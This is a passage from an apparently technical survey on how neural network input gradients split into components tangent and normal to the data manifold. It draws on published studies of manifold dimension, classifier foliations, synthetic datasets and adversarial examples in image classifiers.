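This ratio is 1 for a network that is equally sensitive in all directions on average. In the example it is 0.51, so the local variation of the data changes the output about half as much as isotropic noise of the same total variance. The ratio accounts for normal sensitivity through ‖J‖²_F, but it again depends on the units.

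### Classes on surfaces of different dimension

A handwritten 8 can probably vary in more ways than a 1. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes that images lie on several separate manifolds whose dimensions can differ.

Brown and colleagues tested whether the manifolds are separate using the fact that a continuous decoder with a connected latent space cannot generate a disconnected set. They compared a single autoencoder-based generator for a whole dataset with separate generators for each class, keeping total computation the same. The separate generators reduced a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images from 19.1 to 13.5 for MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 for CIFAR-10. Splitting the images at random instead of by class made both scores worse, so the improvement did not come from the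 extra parameters alone. The evidence is weaker for SVHN, where the random split scored slightly better than the split by class, and for CIFAR-100, where splitting by class made the score much worse. Brown and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-100 has too few images per class.

Their nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension also differed between classes in every dataset except SVHN.

On such data, P_T still has its usual meaning at each image, but k differs between classes. For MNIST, Stanczuk and colleagues estimate that k is 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. With these values, a network with R = 10 on both digits would have a tangent share of 0.48 on the 1s and 0.71 on the 9s. The difference would come entirely from k, so R is the better measure for comparing classes. Using the same k for all images would make the comparison worse, because P_T would include normal directions for some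 classes and omit tangent directions for others.

### Crossings and edges

Brown and colleagues assume that the separate manifolds do not touch. If two of them cross, the crossing point has two tangent spaces. Suppose the data lie on both axes of the plane, and a network's gradient at the origin is (3, 1). The tangent share is 0.9 for the horizontal axis and 0.1 for the vertical one. Local PCA finds equal variance in both directions and keeps both, which gives a share of 1. P_T then keeps every direction in the plane, although a diagonal step leaves the data immediately. The same problem affects any point whose neighbourhood includes the crossing.

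At an edge, the tangent space is still well defined, but the data continue in only one direction along it. If the data lie on the horizontal axis between 0 and 1, only a step to the left from the point 1 stays on the data. For a differentiable function, the values on one side determine the derivative, so J P_T still depends only on the function's values on the data. But tangent noise of finite size moves a point at the edge off the data half the time.

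In high dimensions, many data points lie near an edge. If ten properties of an image vary independently and evenly over fixed ranges, 65 per cent of images have at least one property within 5 per cent of an end of its range.

### Discrete inputs

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a fixed vector, so the possible inputs at one position are separate points, one for each entry in the vocabulary. If a token has probability p, every small enough ball around its vector also has probability p. As the ball's radius r shrinks, log p/log r goes to zero, so the pointwise dimension is 0. Strictly speaking, there are no tangent directions, so P_T = 0 and s = 0 for every network.

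One can still apply PCA to a group of token vectors. P_T then keeps the main directions in which the tokens differ, but a small step in one of these directions does not produce another valid token. The share therefore describes sensitivity to differences between words, extrapolated from infinitesimal changes that cannot occur in real text.

Hidden layers do not create true tangent directions either. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* proves that a map cannot raise the pointwise dimension if it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, and argues that most network layers are such maps. Yet in tests with 10,000 text prompts and three language models, nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension rose in the early layers, so those estimates cannot be tracking the true dimension.

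Digital images are also discrete, but this usually doesn't matter because the steps are small. With 256 brightness levels between 0 and 1, neighbouring values are 0.004 apart, much less than typical test noise with σ = 0.1.

### The signal manifold

Even a well-defined tangent space includes some variation that is irrelevant to the label. In photographs of cats and dogs, for example, the background varies along with the animal, but a good classifier should ignore it. Srinivas and colleagues call the variation that carries label information the signal and the rest the distractor. They separate the two with a mask that selects pixels in each image. The mask must be as small as possible while ensuring that the pixels outside it have the same distribution for every class.

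R averages over all tangent directions, so it can understate a classifier's sensitivity to the ones that carry label information. Suppose 5 of 30 tangent directions carry label information, and the classifier's mean squared sensitivity per direction is 60 times as large along those 5 as along the normal directions. If it ignores the other 25 tangent directions, R is only 60 × 5/30 = 10.

Srinivas and colleagues argue that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier, which outputs the true class probabilities, lie on the signal manifold. By Bayes' rule,

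∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j).

They take each gradient on the right to be tangent to the data manifold by definition, so the left side is tangent too. They then split each gradient into a signal part and a distractor part. The distractor part is the same for every class, and the probabilities p(j | x) sum to 1, so the distractor parts cancel.

Both steps need further assumptions. As the previous section showed, the score of slightly blurred data is almost normal to the manifold. The normal parts cancel if all classes share one surface, but not if the classes lie on separate surfaces, as Brown and colleagues propose they do. Suppose one class lies on the line x₂ = 0 and another on x₂ = 1, both with the same density along the line and noise of σ = 0.1. The gradient of the difference between the two log-probabilities is (0, −100), so the Bayes-optimal classifier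 is sensitive only to the normal direction, and s = 0.

The cancellation can also fail. Suppose images have two pixels, and one class clusters around (1, 1) and (−1, −1) while the other clusters around (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each pixel alone has the same distribution in both classes, so either one meets the definition of a distractor. But identifying the class requires both pixels, and at (1, 1) the optimal classifier is equally sensitive to both. The argument works if the distractor is independent of the label given the signal.

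Srinivas and colleagues describe two cases where their distinction between signal and distractor becomes trivial. In ordinary MNIST, the whole digit helps to predict the label and the background is always zero, so there is no distractor. For their own distractor test, they add a letter to each image. In datasets with many diverse classes, the background itself can indicate the class. If a dataset mixes everyday photographs with images of deep space, no mask leaves a background independent of the label. They attribute this partly to using masks and suggest that a definition based on subspaces could avoid it.

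### Foliations defined by a classifier

Other researchers start from the network instead of the data. Grementieri and Fioresi (2022), in *Model-Centric Data Manifold*, define a matrix at each input x:

G(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ ∇log pᵢ (∇log pᵢ)ᵀ.

A small step in a direction that G sends to zero leaves all class probabilities unchanged to first order. The remaining directions span a space with fewer dimensions than there are classes (at most nine for ten classes), because the weighted sum Σᵢ pᵢ∇log pᵢ is zero.

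In networks with ReLU units, these spaces fit together into surfaces called leaves, which divide the input space like the pages of a book and form a foliation. The logits are linear within each region of a ReLU network, so the gradients span the same space throughout the region and each leaf is flat there. With smooth activation functions, the leaves generally do not exist. Tron and Fioresi (2024), in *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks*, checked this by combining pairs of directions in a way that adds no dimensions if leaves exist. The dimension stayed at 9 for ReLU but rose to about 45 for two smooth activation functions.

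Grementieri and Fioresi propose that all valid images lie on a single leaf. In their MNIST experiments, paths along a leaf connected test digits to each other and even to mirrored digits that resembled letters. Paths from noisy images did not reach clean ones after 10,000 steps. Moving perpendicular to the leaves added noise while the classifier stayed confident. They used a partly trained network because the gradients of a fully trained one nearly vanish at many images. For CIFAR-10, the paths were hard to interpret and looked much like simple blends of the two images.

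The MNIST paths do not prove that the data lie on a single leaf. A step that crosses into another linear region can end slightly off the leaf, and the algorithm does not correct this. Also, if the digits have more than nine intrinsic dimensions, as most estimates suggest, they cannot all lie on a nine-dimensional leaf.

Novelli, Tron and colleagues (2026) follow up this work in *The Geometry of Manifold Learning*, which deals with the boundaries between linear regions. They prove that, for almost all weights, the spaces change abruptly at these boundaries. Setting the spaces to zero on the hyperplanes that contain the boundaries gives a foliation of the whole input space, with leaves of different dimensions. The change affects only a set of measure zero, but it prevents leaves from crossing the hyperplanes, so images on opposite sides are on different leaves. This does not fit the idea of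 a single data leaf. The paper reports no new experiments and leaves the connection with real data to earlier and future work.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues' March 2026 paper defines a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all inputs to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. They measure its dimension with the participation ratio,

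(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the covariance eigenvalues of samples from the set. The ratio is d if the variance is equal in all directions, and 2.2 for the five eigenvalues in the earlier example. For ImageNet classes, it was above 130,000 for a standard network and about 20 for natural images, out of 150,528 input dimensions. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had lower values, but the lowest for CIFAR-10 were still around 250, compared with about 10 for natural images.

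The participation ratio can differ from the number of tangent directions. For points spread evenly over a circle, it is 2, although a circle has only one tangent direction at each point. The perceptual manifold always has full dimension, because the probability changes continuously and so stays above 0.9 after any small enough step. Every direction is therefore tangent at an input inside the range of valid pixel values, even for the most robust network.

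The result also depends on how Salvatore and colleagues find their samples. They start from random noise, which already varies almost equally in all directions. A small change to the noise is enough to make a standard network confident, so the samples keep most of the original spread. The experiment shows that confident inputs exist close to almost any noise image, but it does not sample the set of confident inputs evenly.

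### Data-based and network-based subspaces

A split based on the data fixes the tangent space first and then measures the share of the network's sensitivity that lies in it, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If P_T projects onto the directions tangent to a classifier's own leaf, it keeps every direction that affects the class probabilities to first order, so the tangent share of the class probabilities' Jacobian is 1 by construction, even for an untrained network. A perceptual manifold also gives a share of 1, because all directions are tangent to it. These last two definitions describe which inputs a network treats alike, but they cannot show whether its sensitivity follows the data.

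One can still compare a network-based subspace with the data's tangent space, but the result may differ from the tangent share s. Suppose a network has two outputs, one with a gradient of length 10 in a tangent direction and the other with a gradient of length 1 in a normal direction. Then s is 100/101, or about 0.99, even though only one of the two directions that affect the outputs is tangent.

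Salvatore and colleagues compared the leading covariance eigenvectors of natural images with those of perceptual manifolds in a similar way. The overlap was close to chance for standard networks and slightly higher for the most robust ones. The result for standard networks is not very informative because their perceptual manifolds vary almost equally in all directions, which makes the order of the eigenvectors largely arbitrary.

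## Synthetic data whose tangent spaces are known

For photographs, nobody knows the true tangent spaces, so estimates can't be checked against them. If a researcher generates the data from a formula or a rendering program, the tangent spaces can be derived from that formula or program, and P_T is exact. The researcher can also change k, d and the curvature one at a time.

Such data can also be used to test the estimators. For example, with data on a ten-dimensional sphere in a 1,000-dimensional space, one can write down a function with a per-direction ratio of R = 100, estimate the tangent spaces with local PCA or a diffusion model, and check whether the measured R is close to 100.

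### Linear regression on a subspace

The simplest data manifold is a linear subspace. Suppose the inputs have d = 1,000 coordinates but lie in a subspace of k = 10 dimensions, with variance 1 in each direction of the subspace. The labels are y = w*·x, where w* is a unit vector in the subspace. A linear model f(x) = w·x has gradient w at every input, so splitting its Jacobian means splitting w. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, the component of w in the subspace starts with a squared length of about 0.01, and the component orthogonal to it starts with about 0.99.

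As noted earlier, gradient descent only adds combinations of the inputs to the weights, so the normal part of w never moves. The tangent part converges to w*. After training,

s = 1/(1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.50 and R = (1/10)/(0.99/990) = 100.

The model is 100 times as sensitive per tangent direction as per normal direction, but normal directions still account for half of its total squared sensitivity. Training also raises ‖J‖²_F from 1 to 1.99, which nearly doubles the expected squared response to isotropic noise. This increase is entirely tangent, even though 99 per cent of the noise is normal. A larger response to isotropic noise therefore doesn't show that the model has become more sensitive to leaving the subspace.

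These values reflect the initial weights more than the data. With this initialization and a target of length 1, R is d/k and s is 1/(2 − k/d), which is close to 0.5 whenever k is much smaller than d. A target of length 3 would give s = 0.90 and R = 900.

Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. With learning rate η, each step also multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. Fitting the labels moves the tangent part back towards w*, but nothing counteracts the decay of the normal part. The table uses η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001.

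| Model | Tangent part, squared | Normal part, squared | s | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Trained from weights a tenth as large | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 10,000 |
| Weight decay, 10,000 steps | 0.998 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 740 |
| Weight decay, 50,000 steps | 0.998 | 0.00004 | 1.00 | 2.2 million |

The four trained models give practically the same output at every point of the subspace, so they would perform almost identically on any test set drawn from it. With weight decay, R keeps growing as long as training continues.

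### Noise and depth

*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) starts from the same kind of regression and adds noise in the normal directions, with labels that still depend only on the tangent position. In the example, with plenty of data, noise with standard deviation σ acts on the normal weights like weight decay with λ = σ². With σ = 0.01, these weights take about 100,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7), while the error in the tangent weights shrinks by the same factor in about ten steps. He, Tsai and Ward prove that the time needed also grows as 1/σ² in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units.

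With a finite number N of noisy inputs, the normal weights may not go to zero. If the target is not exactly linear, the part the model cannot fit correlates with the noise by chance, and the best-fitting normal weights are of order 1/(σ√N). For σ = 0.01, this is of order 1 with 10,000 inputs and 0.1 with a million. Slight noise in a small dataset can therefore make a model more sensitive to normal changes than no noise would.

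Depth can change the normal part of w even without noise. In a deep linear network, f is still w·x, but w is a product of weight matrices. Changing the later layers rescales the normal part of w, although the first layer's normal weights stay fixed. He and colleagues show that the normal part tends to shrink if the tangent part starts out too large and to grow if it starts out too small. For the regression example with two layers, their bound implies that the normal part's squared length grows from 0.99 to at least 1.4, so s is at most 0.42. This assumes a very small learning rate, matched layers at the start, and initial tangent weights that already point partly towards w*.

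In fully connected ReLU networks, the components of the first-layer weights perpendicular to all the data also keep their initial values, as He and colleagues prove for both full and stochastic gradient descent. Adam, a popular variant, can change them because it divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If the data lie along the direction (1, 0.1), plain gradient descent changes the weights in the ratio 1 to 0.1, but Adam can change both by about the same amount, which gives the update a normal part.

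### Two-layer ReLU networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, turn this fixed part of the weights into a lower bound on the normal gradient. Their network has m hidden units,

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x),

and sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of N. The vectors wᵢ start with variance 1/d in each coordinate. The output weights uᵢ are +1/√m or −1/√m at random and stay fixed, so gradient descent trains only the first layer.

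A unit is active at x if wᵢ·x is positive, and the gradient of N is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active units. For data in the subspace, wᵢ·x depends only on the tangent part of wᵢ. The random normal parts therefore have no influence on the training or on which units end up active. If a units are active, the normal part of the gradient is a sum of a independent Gaussian vectors, and its expected squared length is

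(a/m) · (d − k)/d.

Melamed and colleagues prove that the actual length is at least √(a(d − k)/(2md)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−(d−k)/16). With half the units active, d = 1,000 and k = 10, the bound is 0.50 and the typical length is 0.70.

They emphasise that a lower-dimensional subspace makes the normal gradient larger. This effect is weak when k is small. Lowering k from 100 to 10 raises the expected squared length only from 0.45 to 0.495. The mean squared sensitivity per normal direction, a/(md), does not depend on k. The theorem does not cover the tangent part of the gradient, so it does not determine s or R.

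A large gradient does not guarantee that a small step changes the predicted class, because units can switch on or off along the way. A second theorem therefore constructs such a step directly. It adds the normal parts of all wᵢ with negative output weights and subtracts those with positive ones. A move in this direction, or in the opposite one, can flip the sign of N at any point of the subspace, so a single normal direction works for every input. The required length is at most

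8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/a′) · √(d/(d − k)),

where a′ is the number of active units whose output weights have the opposite sign to N(x).

The theorem requires d − k ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which allows only four hidden units in the example with d = 1,000 and about 200 for an ImageNet-sized input. Melamed and colleagues call a condition of this kind a limitation of their proof technique. The bound also has large constants. If a quarter of the units count towards a′, it is about 45 times |N(x)|, while an input with 1,000 coordinates of size 1 has a length of only about 32. The guaranteed perturbation is therefore small compared with the input only when the output is small or d is very large.

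Both remedies from the regression example also work here. Reducing the initial standard deviation from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) brings the normal gradient below 1/√d. Weight decay multiplies it by (1 − ηλ)^T over T steps, so with ηλ = 0.0001 and d = 1,000, guaranteeing the same bound takes about 38,000 steps.

Melamed and colleagues then tested three-layer networks on two datasets: random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. At 200 points, they searched for the smallest change that altered the predicted class, either within the data subspace, perpendicular to it or without restriction. Starting the first layer from smaller weights increased the size of this change in the perpendicular and unrestricted searches but made almost no difference within the subspace. This would be expected if the changes found by the unrestricted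 search had mainly depended on weights left over from initialization.

Later papers build on the flat case. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves that the gradient of a two-layer network changes little along directions perpendicular to the data subspace, over distances comparable to the size of adversarial perturbations. So in this setting, the normal part of the Jacobian also predicts the response to fairly large steps. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) uses different assumptions and finds adversarial perturbations of a similar size in one regime and smaller ones in another.

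Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. The argument for the flat case partly extends to them, because it only requires directions perpendicular to every input. A 28-dimensional sphere spans 29 dimensions, so 755 of its 756 normal directions in a 784-dimensional space keep their initial first-layer weights. The exception is the radial direction, which is normal at one point of the sphere and tangent at others. For a curve that winds through every dimension, no direction is perpendicular to all the data, so the theorem does not apply.

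### Concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a dataset of two concentric spheres, with one class on the sphere of radius 1 and the other on the sphere of radius 1.3. At a point x, the only normal direction is x/‖x‖, so P_N = xxᵀ/‖x‖². The main experiments use d = 500, so k = 499 and isotropic noise is 99.8 per cent tangent, whereas for images it is mostly normal.

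The correct split is also reversed. The class depends only on the distance from the centre, so the gradient of an ideal classifier is purely radial, which means that s = 0 and any tangent sensitivity here is an error.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. They then searched for errors on the spheres by repeatedly taking a small step that increased the loss and rescaling the result to its original length. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18, which shows that adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold. For comparison, the two nearest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart, and the surface halfway between the spheres is 0.15 away in the normal direction.

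A simpler network in the same paper shows how this is compatible with near-perfect accuracy. Its output can be written as Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ² − 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. It makes no errors if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was far too low to measure by sampling.

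The gradient has entries 2αᵢzᵢ, so we can calculate the split. At a random point,

s ≈ Var(α) / (mean(α)² + Var(α)).

Suppose the coefficients are normally distributed with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.45. About 65 per cent of them are out of range, the tangent share is 0.24, and R is about 0.0006. A random point is misclassified only about once in 10¹² draws, because the errors in the 500 coefficients average out. A search can still find a misclassified point by moving towards the few axes with the worst coefficients. An average such as R can therefore be close to its ideal value of 0 even when moving in particular tangent directions leads to misclassification.

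Gilmer and colleagues also prove that, for any classifier with error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 500 and an error rate of 1 per cent, that is 0.10. The bound comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spheres, where even a cap with 1 per cent of the surface reaches almost to the equator. It depends on the dimension of the sphere, not that of the space around it. With k = 30 the same formula gives about 0.42, so the result is much weaker for manifolds of the low dimension that most neighbour-based methods estimate for images.

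The errors can be avoided. With unlimited training data, the ellipsoid network learned a perfect boundary. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method gives a nearly perfect robust classifier for the same spheres from a modest amount of data.

### Letters with known transformations

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built FONTS, a dataset of 28 × 28 pixel images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. Each letter is randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The program that transforms the letters is differentiable, so its derivatives with respect to the transformation settings are exact tangent vectors. The letter and the typeface are discrete choices, so the data lie on 10,000 separate surfaces.

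Stutz and colleagues trained convolutional networks on these images and computed 4,377 adversarial examples, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. For each example, they searched for the closest image that the program could produce with the same letter and typeface. The closest image was almost always the original, and its distance from the adversarial example was essentially the full length of the perturbation. They conclude that adversarial examples leave the manifold almost orthogonally. They found the same on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold near each image by the span of its 50 nearest neighbours.

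However, a random perturbation would also be almost orthogonal to the tangent space. If the transformations supply six tangent directions, a random vector in 784 dimensions has on average less than 1 per cent of its squared length in them, and its normal part is 99.6 per cent as long as the full vector. For a perturbation along a gradient with R = 10, the normal part is still 96 per cent as long. The measured distances therefore rule out a very high R but can't show that the networks are unusually sensitive to normal changes.

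Stutz and colleagues also searched along the surfaces by adjusting the transformation settings. They found misclassified letters there too, though these were much harder to find. These images are valid letters that the test set could have contained, so they count as ordinary generalization errors. Training on them improved test accuracy.

### A correct answer off the manifold

The labels in FONTS don't specify what a network should output for an image that is not a letter, so the dataset has no correct normal derivative. *Training Image Derivatives* (Avrutskiy, 2023) defines one for a different task. The input is a 41 × 41 picture of a cube, so d = 1,681, and the network has to output the coordinates of three of the cube's corners. The cube can shift along three axes and rotate about three, so k = 6. For an arbitrary image, the correct output is the corner coordinates of the cube whose picture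 is closest to that image in pixel distance. Avrutskiy calls this function the oracle.

Near the manifold, we can compute the oracle's derivatives without searching for the closest cube. Let T be the matrix whose six columns are the derivatives of the picture with respect to the six motions, and let C′ contain the derivatives of the nine coordinates with respect to the same motions. The oracle's Jacobian is

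C′(TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀ.

The factor (TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀ converts a change in the picture into the cube motion that matches it best. It gives zero for any change perpendicular to the columns of T, so the oracle has s = 1. A network can be wrong by responding to a change that doesn't affect the oracle's output, or by failing to respond to one that does. Reducing a network's sensitivity in all directions reduces the first error but worsens the second.

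Avrutskiy's experiments separate the tangent and normal parts cleanly. Training the network to match the six tangent derivatives as well as the coordinates reduced the test error from 0.43 to 0.075 per cent for a network with 4 million weights. But this training left the normal part largely uncorrected. The network's gradients still looked much as they had after ordinary training, and a perturbation of length 0.02 could undo most of the improvement.

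To correct both, Avrutskiy trained networks to match the oracle's derivatives in random directions. For the largest network, the worst-case growth in relative error per unit length of perturbation fell to 7.9 per cent, and the test error was 0.46 per cent. Training with isotropic noise or penalising the network's derivatives in random directions worked less well. The best network trained on the assumption that outputs should not change was half as robust and had five times the error.

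A random direction is on average only 0.4 per cent tangent by squared length, so the oracle's derivative along it is small. The derivative penalty replaces this small value with zero, which was enough to cause the damage because it also suppresses the tangent response that the task requires.

### Targets that are constant in normal directions

*The Manifold-Index Model* (Wu and Maggioni, 2026) studies a class of targets whose inputs fill a tube around a manifold. The expected label at x is f(Π(x)), where Π(x) is the point on the manifold nearest to x. Moving straight away from the manifold does not change Π(x), so the normal derivative is exactly zero throughout the tube. If the manifold is curved, the tangent derivative changes with distance from it. For a circle, as in the earlier denoiser example, a tangent step of the same length moves the nearest point less when it starts farther outside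 the circle. The gradient still has no normal part, so s = 1.

In general, for a point at displacement z from its nearest manifold point q, the gradient is

E(I − S_z)⁻¹ Df(q)ᵀ,

where the columns of E are perpendicular unit tangent vectors at q, Df(q) is the derivative of f along the manifold, and the matrix S_z describes how the manifold curves towards z. On a flat manifold, S_z is zero and the gradient is the same at every distance.

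This model would test a trained network more strictly than the flat subspace does. Its training inputs vary in every direction, so the labels determine the normal derivatives, and any normal part that remains after training is an error. Wu and Maggioni use the model to analyse their own regression method and do not run this test on neural networks.

Their method also has to find the tangent spaces. Ordinary local PCA cannot do this because inputs in a small ball inside the tube vary equally in all directions, so they select nearby inputs with similar labels. These inputs hardly vary in their position along the manifold but do vary in their distance from it, so the tangent directions are the ones with the smallest variance instead of the largest. The method requires at least as many outputs as tangent directions. Its average angle error falls roughly as N^(−2/(k+4)) for N inputs, so halving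 the error with k = 10 takes about 128 times as much data.

Tangent spaces found in this way are unsuitable for judging s on natural data. They consist of the directions in which the labels change, so a function that fits the labels would have a high tangent share almost by construction.

### What carries over to photographs

Readers may object that all of these datasets are too simple. Photographs have no exact P_T, their variance falls off gradually, and most image classifiers are convolutional rather than fully connected.

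The objection is correct about the numbers. The s of 0.5 in the regression example reflects the scale of the initial weights and the length of the target, so there is no reason to expect the same value in a photograph classifier. Even the ideal value of s depends on the task.

| Data | d | k | Ideal s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on a subspace | 1,000 | 10 | Not determined by the labels |
| Concentric spheres | 500 | 499 | 0 |
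| Cube pictures | 1,681 | 6 | 1 |
| Manifold-index model | Any | Any below d | 1 |

But a single counterexample refutes a general claim, even if its data are unrealistic. The regression example shows that a network can be highly accurate on the manifold and still have high normal sensitivity, and the spheres show that adversarial examples can lie on the manifold.

A mechanism found in synthetic data can carry over to real data if its conditions hold, and He and colleagues checked one on MNIST. They changed the first-layer weights of a trained network along the direction in which the digits vary least, where the variance is zero up to rounding error. The network's output for a digit changed only when they also moved the digit in that direction. The training data had therefore not constrained the weights along that direction, as in the subspace example.

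Most directions in natural images have small but nonzero variance. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 principal components hold 95 per cent of the variance of CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 directions share the remaining 5 per cent, so their average variance is about 250 times lower. In a linear model, gradient descent would adjust the weights in those directions about 250 times more slowly. Initial weights there would fade with long training rather than persist indefinitely, so the length of training is part of the explanation. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* applies the flat theory to language data and likewise predicts that gradients off the data manifold stay close to their initial values.

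Convolutional networks are a harder case because they apply the same small filters at every position. Even a pixel that is black in every training image is processed by filters trained on other parts of the images. Training therefore changes the network's response to that pixel, although the labels still do not determine what the response should be. Melamed and colleagues list convolutional networks among the open questions.

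Simple datasets are useful for testing estimators because a method that misses the tangent space by 30° on the cube pictures, which have k = 6 and no noise, is unlikely to do better on photographs. A method that passes could still fail on photographs, so it makes sense to raise k, the curvature and the noise until it fails. Generated datasets such as MNIST32, the digits that Bordt and colleagues made with a decoder, extend the test to images that look more like real data.

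## What the split shows in trained image classifiers

In ordinary image classifiers, most of the squared input gradient is normal to the estimated data manifold (s is small). In most measurements, the average sensitivity is also higher per tangent direction than per normal direction (R is above 1), but often only slightly. One set of experiments on CIFAR-10 suggests that R is below 1 for networks with little or no regularization.

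### Tangent fractions on six datasets

Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on each of six datasets and measured the tangent fraction √s for the gradient of the predicted class's logit. For a random vector, this fraction is about √(k/d).

The MNIST32 classifier had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and was over 99 per cent accurate. The mean fraction was 0.31, compared with a random baseline of 0.10. Squaring 0.31 gives s ≈ 0.10, which corresponds to R ≈ 11 for k = 10 and d = 1,024. These values of s and R are probably a little low because they come from squaring an average. If the fractions had a standard deviation of 0.15, the mean s would be 0.12 and the corresponding R about 14.

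For the other datasets, Bordt and colleagues show the distributions only as plots, which also cover three kinds of heatmap derived from the gradient. They report that the raw gradient's mean fraction was significantly above random on every dataset, but lower than the heatmaps' mean fractions. The upper end of each plot limits how large s can be.

| Dataset | Random fraction | Gradient's mean fraction | Upper end of plot | s at upper end | R at upper end |
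|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST32 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 180 |
| MNIST256 | 0.012 | – | 0.30 | 0.09 | 650 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.27 (15 images) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.35 | – | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| Retina photographs | 0.20 | – | 0.60 | 0.36 | 13 |

The CIFAR-10 mean comes from a user study with a pool of only 15 test images. That mean gives s ≈ 0.07 and R ≈ 1.6. On every dataset in the table except MNIST32, the normal part makes up more than about 60 per cent of the squared gradient for nearly every image.

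The X-ray result is doubtful because the random fraction of 0.35 is close to the top of the plot. If the gradient's mean lies between 0.35 and the baseline of 0.20 that Bordt and colleagues report, R is below 1, which means the gradient is less aligned than a random vector. The 0.20 baseline could still be right if many of the decoder's 7,168 tangent vectors are nearly linear combinations of the others, because the tangent space would then have fewer dimensions.

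These fractions all describe one row of the Jacobian, the gradient of the predicted class. The fraction for the whole Jacobian is an average of the rows' fractions, weighted by the rows' squared lengths, so it can differ.

### Enlarging the digits

MNIST256, an enlarged version of MNIST32, has the same k but a larger d of 65,536. Bordt and colleagues found lower tangent fractions on MNIST256 and conjectured that gradients are harder to align with the manifold when k/d is smaller.

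A lower fraction does not imply a lower R, however. If R stayed at 11, the fraction would still fall from 0.31 to about 0.04 because there are more normal directions. The lower fractions on MNIST256 would therefore show weaker alignment per direction only if their mean were below 0.04.

The effect of enlargement on s also depends on how the classifier uses the extra pixels. Suppose we enlarge each digit by replacing each pixel with an 8 × 8 block of identical pixels, which is simpler than the experiment's bilinear interpolation. A classifier can then shrink the image back to 32 × 32 and apply the MNIST32 network.

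- If it averages each block, its gradient is constant within each block, as the tangent vectors are. The share s stays at 0.10 and R rises to about 700.
- If it reads only one pixel from each block, 63/64 of the squared gradient lies in differences between pixels of the same block, which never occur in the data. The share falls to 0.0015, while R stays at about 10.

Both classifiers give the same output for every enlarged digit. The tangent fraction therefore partly measures how a classifier responds to pixel patterns absent from the data.

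Bordt and colleagues also switched to a larger convolutional network, a ResNet-18, for MNIST256 and trained it with an initial learning rate 100 times as high. The drop in the tangent fraction may come partly from these changes.

### Training and generalization

At the start of training on MNIST32, the gradient was no more aligned with the tangent space than a random vector. Its tangent fraction rose rapidly early on, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also trained a network on random labels and concluded that networks learn some properties of the manifold independently of the labels. This fits the earlier observation that updates to first-layer weights are combinations of the inputs whatever the labels are. That argument applies only loosely, however, to a convolutional network trained with Adam.

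The decline could come from greater sensitivity to normal changes or from lower sensitivity to tangent ones. If s falls from 0.2 to 0.1, for example, the squared normal part could have grown from 4 to 9 while the squared tangent part stayed at 1, or the squared tangent part could have shrunk from 2.25 to 1 while the squared normal part stayed at 9. Distinguishing these cases requires reporting ‖J P_T‖²_F and ‖J P_N‖²_F separately.

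High accuracy does not guarantee alignment either. Bordt and colleagues prove this with a closed curve made of straight edges, with half its length parallel to the first coordinate axis and half perpendicular to it. Points are labeled by the sign of their first coordinate, with a small gap between the classes. An infinitely wide two-layer network that separates the classes by the largest possible margin makes no errors, and its gradient points along the first coordinate everywhere. The share s is therefore 1 on about half of the curve and 0 on the rest.

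The average of s over the curve is about 0.5, far above the random value of 1/d when d is large. The theorem therefore shows that a perfect classifier can have a purely normal gradient at many inputs, but not that its average alignment is poor. In the previous section's regression example, even the average share varied, from 0.50 to almost 1, among models with practically the same predictions.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to increase its loss, raised the mean fraction on MNIST32 from 0.31 to 0.68. This corresponds to s ≈ 0.46 and R ≈ 87, so slightly more than half of the gradient's squared length is still in the normal part. If the tangent part kept its size, the squared length of the normal part fell to about an eighth of its earlier value.

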